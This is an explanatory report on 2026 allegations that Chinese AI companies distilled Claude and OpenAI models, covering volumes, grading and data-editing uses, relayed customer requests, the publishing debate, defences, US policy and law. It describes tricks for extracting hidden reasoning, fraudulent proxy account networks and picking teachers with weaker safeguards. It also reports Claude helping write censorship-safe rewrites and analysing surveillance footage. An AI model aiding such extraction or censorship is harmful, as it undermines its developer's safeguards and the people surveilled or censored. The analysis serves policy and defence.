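DeepSeek's assistant shares some of ChatGPT's style, but the web pages DeepSeek has acknowledged explain that at least as well as the suspected accounts do. Its answers on Chinese politics must have come largely from sources other than ChatGPT. OpenAI could narrow down the source of the refusals by counting how many of the suspected accounts' prompts ChatGPT declined. If ChatGPT declined almost none, DeepSeek's models must have learned to refuse from other text.

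## Account records published by Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies in 2026

Anthropic has given a fuller account than OpenAI of what Chinese companies collected from its models. In February and September 2026, it published counts of exchanges with Claude that it attributes to particular companies and described what those companies were seeking. OpenAI and three US agencies published their own disclosures in September. The descriptions matter more for alignment than the totals, because a student model would learn very different things from a million programming answers than from a million graded conversations.

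### Volumes and periods

In its February post, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts among them. Its September report added Alibaba, Zhipu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime, and gave volumes for five of the seven companies.

| Accuser | Company | Period | Volume | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe alternatives |
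| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Its own users' conversations, replayed to Claude |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, software engineering |
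| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, customers' requests |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Cleaning of reasoning traces, grading |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, customers' requests |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot AI, perhaps with others | 24 and 25 July 2026 | Up to 16,000 requests | Hidden reasoning |
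| NSA, FBI and CISA, September | Six companies | Since late 2024 | Billions of tokens | Reasoning, coding, agents' tasks |

The periods differ too much for these totals to be ranked or added up. Alibaba's total is 12 times DeepSeek's, but it covers three months and DeepSeek's covers two weeks. The daily averages are about 1.6 million exchanges for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Zhipu and 20,000 for Xiaomi. These averages are also uncertain, because Anthropic may have chosen the busiest days for the companies with short periods. DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold between the two disclosures, which could mean that DeepSeek collected far more or that Anthropic got better at detecting it.

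The agencies gave the vaguest figure. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that their advisory of 8 September describes billions of tokens taken over "millions of interactions", far fewer than the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). StepFun is missing from Anthropic's report, and Xiaomi and SenseTime are missing from the advisory, so the agencies seem to have had some information from elsewhere, although they also drew on the companies' disclosures.

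### Mostly code and reasoning

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, mostly on software engineering and long tasks for agents, and converted the results into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. MiniMax also targeted coding and tool use, and it evidently wanted the most capable teacher model. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

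This material would pass on few of Claude's refusals, but agent transcripts could pass on behavior closer to alignment. If Claude asks the user before deleting a database, or admits that a test failed, training on that transcript pushes the student model to do the same. Anthropic does not say whether the companies kept such examples.

Zhipu's campaign shows how a teacher's safeguards can affect the choice of teacher. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted training data on cyber tasks and first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model. Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards made the attempt so unproductive. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker.

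Suppose Fable declines 400 of 1,000 cyber requests and another model declines 50. A developer who switches to the second model gets 950 usable answers instead of 600, and the data used to train a student model then contains at most 50 refusals. Companies that want capability will tend to choose the teacher that refuses least, so the student may end up less cautious than the average American model, even if it copies its teacher faithfully.

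### Claude as a grader

Three of the companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, also used Claude to judge answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude served as the reward model in reinforcement learning.

If the student writes four answers to a question about mixing two medicines and Claude scores them 9, 7, 7 and 5 out of 10, the average is 7. Training therefore pushes the student towards the first answer and away from the last, each with a weight of 2, and gives the other two no weight. If the first answer told the user to check with a pharmacist and the last was breezily confident, the student becomes slightly more inclined to recommend a pharmacist. This could become a habit after thousands of such questions.

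The developer and Claude share control over the result. DeepSeek would have written the rubric and could have included any criterion, even compliance with Chinese content rules. But Claude has to interpret criteria such as "avoids harmful advice". On a request about picking locks, it might score a helpful answer above a refusal, or the reverse, and the student model would move towards Anthropic's view of when caution becomes excessive.

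DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than MiniMax (150,000 against 13 million), but grading needs much less volume. If a third of DeepSeek's exchanges were grading tasks and each covered four answers, Claude would have graded 200,000 answers, not far short of the 255,864 in UltraFeedback. DeepSeek could also have trained its own reward model on those grades and used it to score as many answers as it liked without Claude.

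The effect on opinions is probably smaller, judging by the ordinary preference data in *Value Drifts*. Claude's grades would have mattered most on prompts where the student sometimes helped and sometimes refused, or argued both sides of a dispute. Anthropic has not published the rubrics or the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how many prompts were like this.

For its cyber data, Zhipu collected answers mainly from the other US company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to evaluate them. GLM 5.3 may therefore have learned from answers that Claude helped select but did not write. Claude's influence would be hard to detect with tests of style or self-identification.

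### Claude as an editor of training data

Zhipu also used Claude to edit training data. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June that passed through a program Zhipu had built to clean reasoning traces. It attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and says most of them were used to clean text that had already been collected. Zhipu had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks and supply solutions as well.

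To clean a messy trace, the developer has Claude rewrite it and saves the result as the answer the student should give. The training loss is then computed on Claude's words, whoever wrote the original. The student learns Claude's phrasing and order of presentation from every cleaned example, which strongly influences its style.

Cleaning could also remove passages in which the model considers whether to help at all. These sometimes appear in reasoning traces alongside false starts and doubts, and an editor asked for a clean solution might well cut them. The student would then learn to go straight from the request to the answer, much as the student in *DART* learned its teacher's reasoning without its restraint.

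Filtering has a different effect because it changes which texts the student trains on. Suppose Zhipu sends 100,000 traces for cleaning, 1,000 of them on risky subjects, and Claude declines to process 400 of the risky ones. The student then trains on 600 risky examples instead of 1,000, and the missing ones are those Claude found most objectionable. The student gets less practice at answering such requests, but it doesn't learn to refuse them, because it was shown no refusals.

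Xiaomi allegedly went further by having Claude turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges and write both the developer's request and the assistant's reply. Two copies of ChatGPT had similarly written both sides of the conversations in UltraChat. When the American model writes both sides, it influences the requests as well as the replies that the student model is trained on. Invented users are probably more polite and better organised than real ones, and a student trained on few examples of hostile users may handle them badly.

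### Politically safe alternatives

Only the third use is aimed directly at values. In its February post, Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The phrase could mean two things. Claude may have written safer replies, for example answering a question about a jailed dissident with a general account of China's courts. DeepSeek would then fine-tune its model on the original question paired with that reply. Or Claude may have rewritten the questions, for example changing "Why was he jailed?" to "How does the appeals process work?" DeepSeek could then train its model to answer the second question when a user asks the first. Either way, the model would learn to deflect politically sensitive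 prompts, possibly from a modest number of examples.

This is a strange kind of alignment transfer, because the student model would learn from Claude how to change the subject smoothly but would enforce Beijing's limits. Liu and colleagues got evasive answers from Chinese models when they asked in Chinese. One would expect this training to produce such answers, but staff-written examples would produce them too.

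Anthropic does not say how many of these tasks there were, and it inferred their purpose. DeepSeek could have wanted the text to test a filter or to build a classifier of sensitive questions. Claude evidently completed at least some of the tasks, so Anthropic's training did not stop it from helping with censorship when a request presented the work as rewriting.

### Customers' requests passed on to Claude

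Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek allegedly sent Claude requests from selected customers who were using its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, according to Anthropic, which found no sign that the customers saw the replies.

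The customers apparently did not know this. One, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to what appeared to be Kimi and asked whether the person the cameras tracked was behaving abnormally. Others exposed passwords and internal company documents.

Real customers ask for all sorts of things, so their requests resemble the ShareGPT conversations more than a set of chosen programming problems. Some would draw opinions, advice or refusals from Claude. A student model trained on the saved exchanges could pick up more of Claude's general behaviour than one trained on the same number of targeted coding answers. DeepSeek would have narrowed its data by selecting coding customers.

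Relaying also complicates the tests of Chinese models. Anyone who queried Kimi through Moonshot's servers while Moonshot was relaying requests may have been measuring Claude. Moonshot's total traffic is not public, so 30,000 relayed requests a day could be a large or a tiny share of it. Claude probably did not write most of the replies that Quelle and colleagues got when they tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's servers, because Kimi K3 wrote up far fewer of the claims critical of China than Claude Opus 5 did.

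### OpenAI on Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI said it had found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, as Ruberry (2026) reported that day in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said the campaign began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also said that nobody had broken into its systems or read stored chats.

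Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied only a core of the activity to people linked to Moonshot, and could not establish whether all the operators belonged to one group. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. He spoke hours after the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

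Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that the campaign may have helped to train Kimi K3, but the dates make a later model more likely. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the burst of 24 and 25 July began, and would have had to use anything collected earlier in the month within two weeks.

In October, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, which carries a Reuters report, identifies the resulting models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, released on 17 October. DeepSeek's model came out about six weeks after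 Astra, which is enough time for fine-tuning but hardly enough for pretraining a new model.

According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the sources said that tighter defences at Anthropic had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. Anthropic describes the same kind of move at Zhipu. If Moonshot did make this move, K3.1 Pro should predict Astra's text much better than K3 does, and Claude's text only a little better. Anyone with the weights of both Kimi models could test this with the comparison that Rawat and colleagues devised.

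### How far the records can be trusted

Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to make these accusations. It competes with the companies it names, and it argues in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. But it also disclosed awkward details that it would probably have left out if it were inventing the accusations. It admits that Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and that Claude analysed surveillance records for a user it links to the Chinese military.

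Outsiders cannot check the attributions because the raw records are private. In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that saw the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's with the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is strong if Anthropic has described it correctly. An independent auditor could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, but nobody has published such an audit.

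The number of exchanges attributed to each company is less certain than the companies' identities. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an error in separating them would raise one company's count and lower another's. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and do research on model design, and Anthropic does not say whether the 151 million exchanges include that ordinary engineering work.

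A large number of exchanges also doesn't imply a large training set. An agent working on a programming task may send a request after every step. At 100 requests per task, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come from about 1.5 million tasks, and the developer would discard the failures and near-duplicates. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to edit text it already had. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are therefore not directly comparable to UltraChat's 1.47 million conversations.

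Collecting Claude's outputs doesn't prove that a company trained on them either, but Anthropic claims more than that outputs were collected. It says that transcripts Alibaba collected helped train Qwen models, which it names. It also says that SenseTime, which bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could have seen what SenseTime did with the data. Anthropic doesn't say whether it learned about the Qwen training in a similar way, which makes that claim hard to assess.

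The accusers' agreement adds some weight to their claims, but less than three separate discoveries would. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so the agencies and OpenAI may have started from some of the same leads. The Astra report relies on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to confirm it.

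None of the accounts breaks down its published volumes to show how many exchanges involved refusals, political questions or grading tasks, though these would be the most useful figures for alignment. The February list of DeepSeek's targets makes all three uses plausible, and a breakdown of the 150,000 exchanges would be enough to show how large they were.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

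The accused companies have said little. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters about Astra. On 12 October, Anthropic repeated the accusation about Z.ai's cyber training in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) and estimated that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

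The Chinese government has responded more fully. In April, Kratsios sent US agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Chen and Li (2026) reported the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, and added that the advisory had offered no evidence.

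The ministry also defended distillation, calling it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another's models. In July it had said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Some evidence supports this claim. Part of the training data for Olmo 3, an American model, came from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Google DeepMind trained experimental Gemini student models on answers from Kimi and GLM.

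The ministry did not address one difference between those examples and the accusations. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published the weights of R1 and QwQ for anyone to download, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids using its answers to train a competitor. By arguing that distillation is normal, the ministry answered the complaint about copying, but not the complaints about fraudulent accounts or about customers whose requests went to another company without their knowledge.

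## Whether withholding research papers would stop the transfer

Apart from the dispute between Anthropic and Beijing over models' answers, there is a debate, mostly among researchers, about whether to publish less alignment research. Alignment papers describe methods for training an assistant to refuse requests or follow written principles, and a government that wants chatbots to keep quiet about dissidents can use the same methods. One reply is that withholding the papers wouldn't stop a developer who can copy an assistant by distillation, which requires only its answers.

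### The case that alignment research helps censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The same kind of training can make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or a historical fact, and whoever controls the training chooses which. Ball and Hackemann sort the methods by what a censor would need. Filtering the pretraining text requires the whole training pipeline and a huge amount of computing, but the model never learns the missing facts. Fine-tuning and RLHF require only the model's weights and less computing, though jailbreaks or further training can undo the results. System prompts and filters around the model are quick and easy to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

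Much of their evidence comes from China. They cite a report that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also cite Financial Times journalists who watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because of a filter.

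An essay in the online publication Reboot goes further and describes alignment as censorship, because both control what a model can output by changing the probabilities of its next words. It grants that censorship is not always objectionable. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, about totalitarian governments and alignment, one person is much less worried. They think alignment is so difficult that humanity would be very lucky if an advanced AI followed any human-defined values.

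Ball and Hackemann oppose halting alignment research and want companies to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Ball wants users to be able to understand what an AI system "provides, withholds, or refuses to answer", according to LMU Munich's *The other side of AI safety*. The LessWrong post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that openness attracts talented researchers and speeds up work on safety methods. It quotes Toner's warning that if the US government restricted publishing, a significant number of researchers would choose to work elsewhere.

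### The reply from distillation

If a developer can copy an assistant's behaviour from its answers, withholding a research paper does not stop the copying as long as those answers stay available.

Student models do copy some behaviours. They quickly picked up ChatGPT's tone and format, and fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's conversations shifted their opinions. They picked up refusals only when the training data contained them. No experiment using saved answers has shown that a student also learns to keep refusing a persistent user. To copy that, a developer would need many conversations in which the user kept pushing and the teacher kept declining.

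Customers can see the outputs of any assistant that a company sells. OpenAI never published a full description of how it trained o1, but anyone with an account could collect o1's answers. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the o1 preview. This shows that keeping the training method private only briefly kept rivals from getting similar results, though it does not prove that R1 learned from o1.

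Much alignment research never reaches a product. An academic group may publish a new way of making refusals harder to break after testing it on one small model. No commercial assistant has the new behaviour, so other developers can't copy it by training on an assistant's answers. Withholding the paper would keep the method from everyone, including companies that wanted to use it for safety.

Even when both premises hold, copying a Western model gives a censor little of what they want. In the test by Liu and colleagues, US models refused far fewer requests for help with political activity in China than Chinese models did. A perfect copy of Claude would discuss Tiananmen and help plan petitions far more often than the Chinese regulator would accept. The reply therefore answers the hope that secrecy would deny Chinese companies a polite and cautious assistant. It does not answer Ball and Hackemann's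 worry that a government could use the methods to train in different limits, because copying an assistant does not change its limits.

### What a censor still has to know

The simplest way to make a model give state-approved political answers is supervised fine-tuning on sensitive questions paired with approved answers, a method that OpenAI described in detail in 2022. An employee who wrote one answer every five minutes would finish 10,000 in about 833 hours, or five months of full-time work. A company could therefore produce enough examples to cover the regulator's whole list of forbidden prompts without using an American model.

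Renting an American model makes the work faster. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives and grade answers. In its February post on distillation, Anthropic adds that companies also use Claude to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning requires. It describes this as one of the campaigns' two main goals, along with collecting answers to train on. But a company's own staff still have to decide which answers are acceptable, write the grading criteria and run the training.

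In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. He considers most distillation fairly benign, since developers mostly use the other model to process and refine data they already have. But he says a laboratory without a full training pipeline for some skill can make massive gains by quickly distilling data from the leading model in that area. The laboratory can thus acquire the skill without knowing how the teacher model learned it. It would have to go back to the teacher for the next skill unless it had built its own pipeline in the meantime.

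A rented model can also explain methods directly. Claude was trained on many machine learning papers, and Anthropic says Alibaba used it for research on model design. An assistant can competently explain how reinforcement learning from human feedback works, but it learned most of this from published research. If researchers had kept a method secret, the assistant would have to work it out itself to explain it, which is becoming less far-fetched as models improve.

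Chatbot distillation also relied heavily on published research. Self-Instruct, Alpaca and UltraFeedback were all published recipes, and BELLE's developers adapted Alpaca's within days. Distillation can transfer an assistant's behaviour without publication, but the knowledge of how to use its answers probably spread through publication, because Chinese developers could read it in English, with code. Nobody can withdraw those papers now, and Chinese researchers publish methods of their own. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Ball and Hackemann list among the standard variants of preference training.

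Withholding papers could affect only methods that are still new. Methods that make refusals harder to break or filters more accurate would probably help a censor most, since users can often get past Chinese models' political refusals. Methods based on written guidelines, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, could also help. Ball and Hackemann point out that a company using them can change its model's limits by editing a document, without collecting new rankings and retraining a reward model. For example, if the document has an instruction for the grading model to prefer the less harmful answer, a censor can add an instruction to prefer the answer that better protects national unity.

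Withholding such methods could harm people outside China, who also depend on Chinese models refusing dangerous requests. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, US government testers judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to get around. A published method for sturdier refusals could help Zhipu fix that, but it could also help Zhipu stop Chinese users from getting around political refusals. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship.

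The table compares the three ways in which an American developer's work can reach a Chinese one.

| What passes | Research papers | Open weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and format | Described only | Completely | Mostly, and quickly |
| Refusals | The policy and examples, if published | Completely, until someone trains them away | Only if the developer collects them |
| Opinions | Described only | Completely | In part, through the wording of answers |
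| Resistance to pressure | The method for building it | As much as the model has | Not shown for saved answers alone |
| Method for training new behaviour | Yes | No, but the weights are a starting point | Little, apart from explanations of known methods |
| Filters outside the model | The design, if published | No | No |
| Whether the source can stop it later | Not after publication | Not after the first download | Yes for new answers, no for saved ones |

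Ball and Hackemann also describe a transfer in the other direction. They cite studies in which Western models, pretrained on web text that Chinese censors had shaped, gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese. This transfer did not require American companies to read research papers on how to censor.

### Terms of use and regional blocks

Outputs are the only channel a company can still control after release, because it runs the model and can refuse service. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that it would block API traffic from countries where it does not offer the service, and the block took effect in China on 9 July. Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw suspicious extraction of data through OpenAI's API that autumn. If their account is right, the block did not keep determined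 users out.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic says distillers get round this by buying access from proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. By October, according to CNN Chile, Anthropic was describing networks of hundreds of thousands of accounts, opened with false identities and stolen payment methods. Other routes listed in the US agencies' September advisory include cloud providers, third-party aggregators and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", according to Caixin Global.

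Simple usage limits do not work against such networks. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. A company has to notice that hundreds of accounts are doing the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts look like data collection.

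Regional blocks also unintentionally help distillers by creating a market for resold access among people in China who simply want to use Claude. Those customers' ordinary requests make the distillers' requests harder to spot.

### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new defences cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, but this estimate covers only Claude's reasoning, not its finished answers. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens taken is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same 90% to 99% reduction.

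Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because it considers reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillers. One trick for extracting them is to ask Claude to repeat its reasoning character by character, and one laboratory tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, according to CNN Chile. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalises persistent abusers. New accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and since 24 September it has charged for certain blocked requests.

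Anthropic says that its classifier mistakenly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Whether that is low depends on how rare distillation is. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the classifier catches 95% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 from distillers and, at an error rate of 0.1%, another 999 from legitimate customers. Just over half of the blocked requests would be legitimate, and some of those customers might have to pay for them. Anthropic acknowledges costs to users and says it has turned away significant revenue.

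Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its defences look better than they are when distillers learn to hide. If distillers took 100 units of data before the new defences and 21 after, and Anthropic detected 90 of the first and 1 of the second, detected extraction would have fallen by 99% but actual extraction by 79%. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. Its measurement also covers only its own platform, while distillers spread their traffic over other companies' clouds and models, as Zhipu did for its cyber data.

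The defences protect a model's manner and values less well than its reasoning. A developer who wants Claude's tone, opinions or usual way of declining can find them in the finished answers, which Anthropic has to show to customers. Cutting volume would not protect them very well either. If the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February had fallen by 90% to 99%, between 1,500 and 15,000 would have remained, and Google DeepMind's student models took on some of Gemini's odd habits from 10,000 answers. A cut in volume would hinder a company that wants millions of programming transcripts much more than one that wants to copy a model's manner.

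### Washington's measures

US policy aims mainly to control who gets access and to make restrictions harder to evade. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios, the office's director, promised to share intelligence with US AI companies about foreign distillers and their tactics, and to help them coordinate and develop best practices. He also said the government would explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the memorandum imposes no penalties on anyone.

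Kratsios wrote that the distillation campaigns let foreign actors strip out security protocols and undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That claim holds only if the original mechanisms would otherwise transfer along with the answers. The experiments suggest that some do and others don't, depending on the prompts.

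On 5 June the White House followed with a presidential memorandum requiring agencies to partner with private companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global.

Congress has a more forceful proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 8283 on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. When Just Security analysed the bill, it still needed approval from the full House and the Senate. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the organisations that had extracted data from US models and the networks that sold them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and update its findings every year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add the organisations to the Entity List, which restricts exports of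 US technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze their property in the United States.

A companion article, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, argues that such penalties are necessary because private defences let distillers benefit greatly at almost no cost. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List first, then imposing full blocking sanctions if they do not stop. But its own example of Zhipu gives reason to doubt that this would work. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic says the company was still extracting data from Claude in summer 2026. A listing can make chips harder to buy, but it does not close proxy accounts. The article also cites evidence that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

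Cooperation among the US companies may do more than withholding papers, since a distiller that Anthropic has blocked can move to OpenAI. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little about distillation through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

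Chinese commentators tend to read the measures as trade policy. A commentary from Fudan University calls the memorandum part of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

### The July letter

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also objected in a letter he published on 24 July 2026, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global, the signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection. They described distillation as common and essential for evaluating and improving models, in the tradition of open-source software since the 1980s. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction instead of sweeping restrictions.

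The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, Hugging Face distributes open ones, and Meta released an open-weight model in August that it had trained partly by distillation. Microsoft's signature is more surprising, since the company is a major investor in OpenAI and its researchers had reported the suspected extraction in 2024.

Their point about common practice is hard to dispute. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal analysis that reaches much the same conclusion as the letter, includes both remarks. Neither the analysis nor the letter defends the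 use of fraudulent accounts.

A rule against training on another model's answers would be hard to enforce without also catching the people the letter's signatories want to protect. A student who downloads UltraChat, a start-up that uses GPT to clean its data and a company that hires a proxy network all train on answers from American models, but only the last has deceived anyone to get them.

### What the law covers

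US law has no specific offence of distillation, and Sokhansanj finds that most existing legal categories do not fit it. Copyright protects works with human authors, so a company can't easily claim it over text that its model wrote. Patents cover inventions, and collecting a model's answers does not in itself use a patented method. A trade secret must be secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

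The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may fit better. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it to cover entering off-limits parts of a computer system, but not using permitted access for a bad purpose. An account holder who saves Claude's answers and trains on them has probably broken only the terms of use. Someone who returns under a false name after Anthropic has banned them may have broken the Act. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get records from a public state website.

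Parts of his July analysis are now out of date. He wrote that there was no evidence that distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, and that the trade-secret case would be different if they could. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both alleged campaigns to extract it. He also took DeepSeek's small total in Anthropic's February post as a sign that it might have distilled no more than other companies do, but Anthropic's September count was far higher. If the companies can prove that hidden reasoning got out, their trade-secret claims would be stronger by his standard. The finished answers, which carry most of an assistant's manner and refusals, would still have the least protection.

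Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommended in 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service, according to Just Security, though an indictment would have little force against people in China. Sokhansanj warns against treating a model's answers as property, arguing that AI companies learned from everyone else's work and should not get broad rights to stop others learning from theirs. Critics made the same charge when Anthropic published its accusations in February (Fortune, 2026). Just Security responds that scraping websites is different from running tens of thousands of fake accounts, and that the US government's security interest doesn't depend on the companies' innocence.

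Sokhansanj would like government testers to first find out whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. They could answer much of that question by training copies of the same open model on different sets of an American assistant's answers, with and without refusals, and testing how each copy responds when users press it to drop its safeguards. The US companies have the answers they sent to suspected accounts, so they could supply realistic training sets.

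### Routes that stay open

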